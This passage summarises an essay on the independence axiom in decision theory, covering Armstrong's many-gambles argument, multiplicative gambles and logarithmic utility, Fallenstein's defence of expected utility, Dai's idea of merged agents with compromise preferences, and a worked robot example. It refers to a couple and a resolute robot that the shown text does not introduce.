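*On The Independence Axiom* discusses two other arguments for expected utility that do not rely on exploitation. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent facing many independent gambles will act much like an expected-utility maximiser even without the axiom. If each of 100 gambles has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. With 10,000 gambles, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is only 500, so the risk becomes small compared with the mean.

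The essay objects that gains often multiply instead of adding up. For example, a gamble that doubles your wealth or cuts it by 60 per cent, at even odds, raises it by 20 per cent on average, but one win and one loss leave you with 80 per cent of what you had. This is a good objection to maximising average wealth but not to maximising expected utility, because an agent with logarithmic utility of wealth turns the gamble down. Commenters made a similar point about the essay's main example of a rational agent that doesn't follow the axiom, which maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The author replied that this agent uses a logarithm only when gains multiply and counts money directly when they add up, so its choice between two gambles can depend on what it mixes them with.

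The other argument is Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility. She imagines a perfectly rational AI that considers every complete plan, each a table of what to do in every situation, and picks the one that best fits your preferences. She argues that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better before the experiment. The essay accepts this argument within her setup but rejects the setup, because real agents make their choices over time.

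But the setup alone does not lead to independence. An AI that picks one complete plan and never reconsiders it could rank the plans by a constrained objective without contradicting itself. Fallenstein also needs the premise about experiments. The couple would reject that premise, because learning that the job had fallen through would not change which plan they preferred.

Some capable agents might move away from expected utility. Dai suggested in the 2009 discussion that agents who understand each other well enough could agree to share a single compromise set of preferences, and that those preferences need not be consistent with maximising expected utility. Two AI systems that merge and insist on giving each goal a fair chance would be an example, unless they toss a coin to choose the goal before they build their successor.

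It can also be hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent maximises expected utility. A robot that values each unit of margin at 5 units of reward is an ordinary maximiser. After tails, it values Fast at 5 and Careful at 2, so in the original tree it behaves just like the resolute robot. Their behaviour differs if idling gives a margin of only 0.2. The maximiser still takes Fast every time and averages a margin of −0.4, while the resolute robot takes Fast on a fifth of the runs that land tails and keeps its average at 0.
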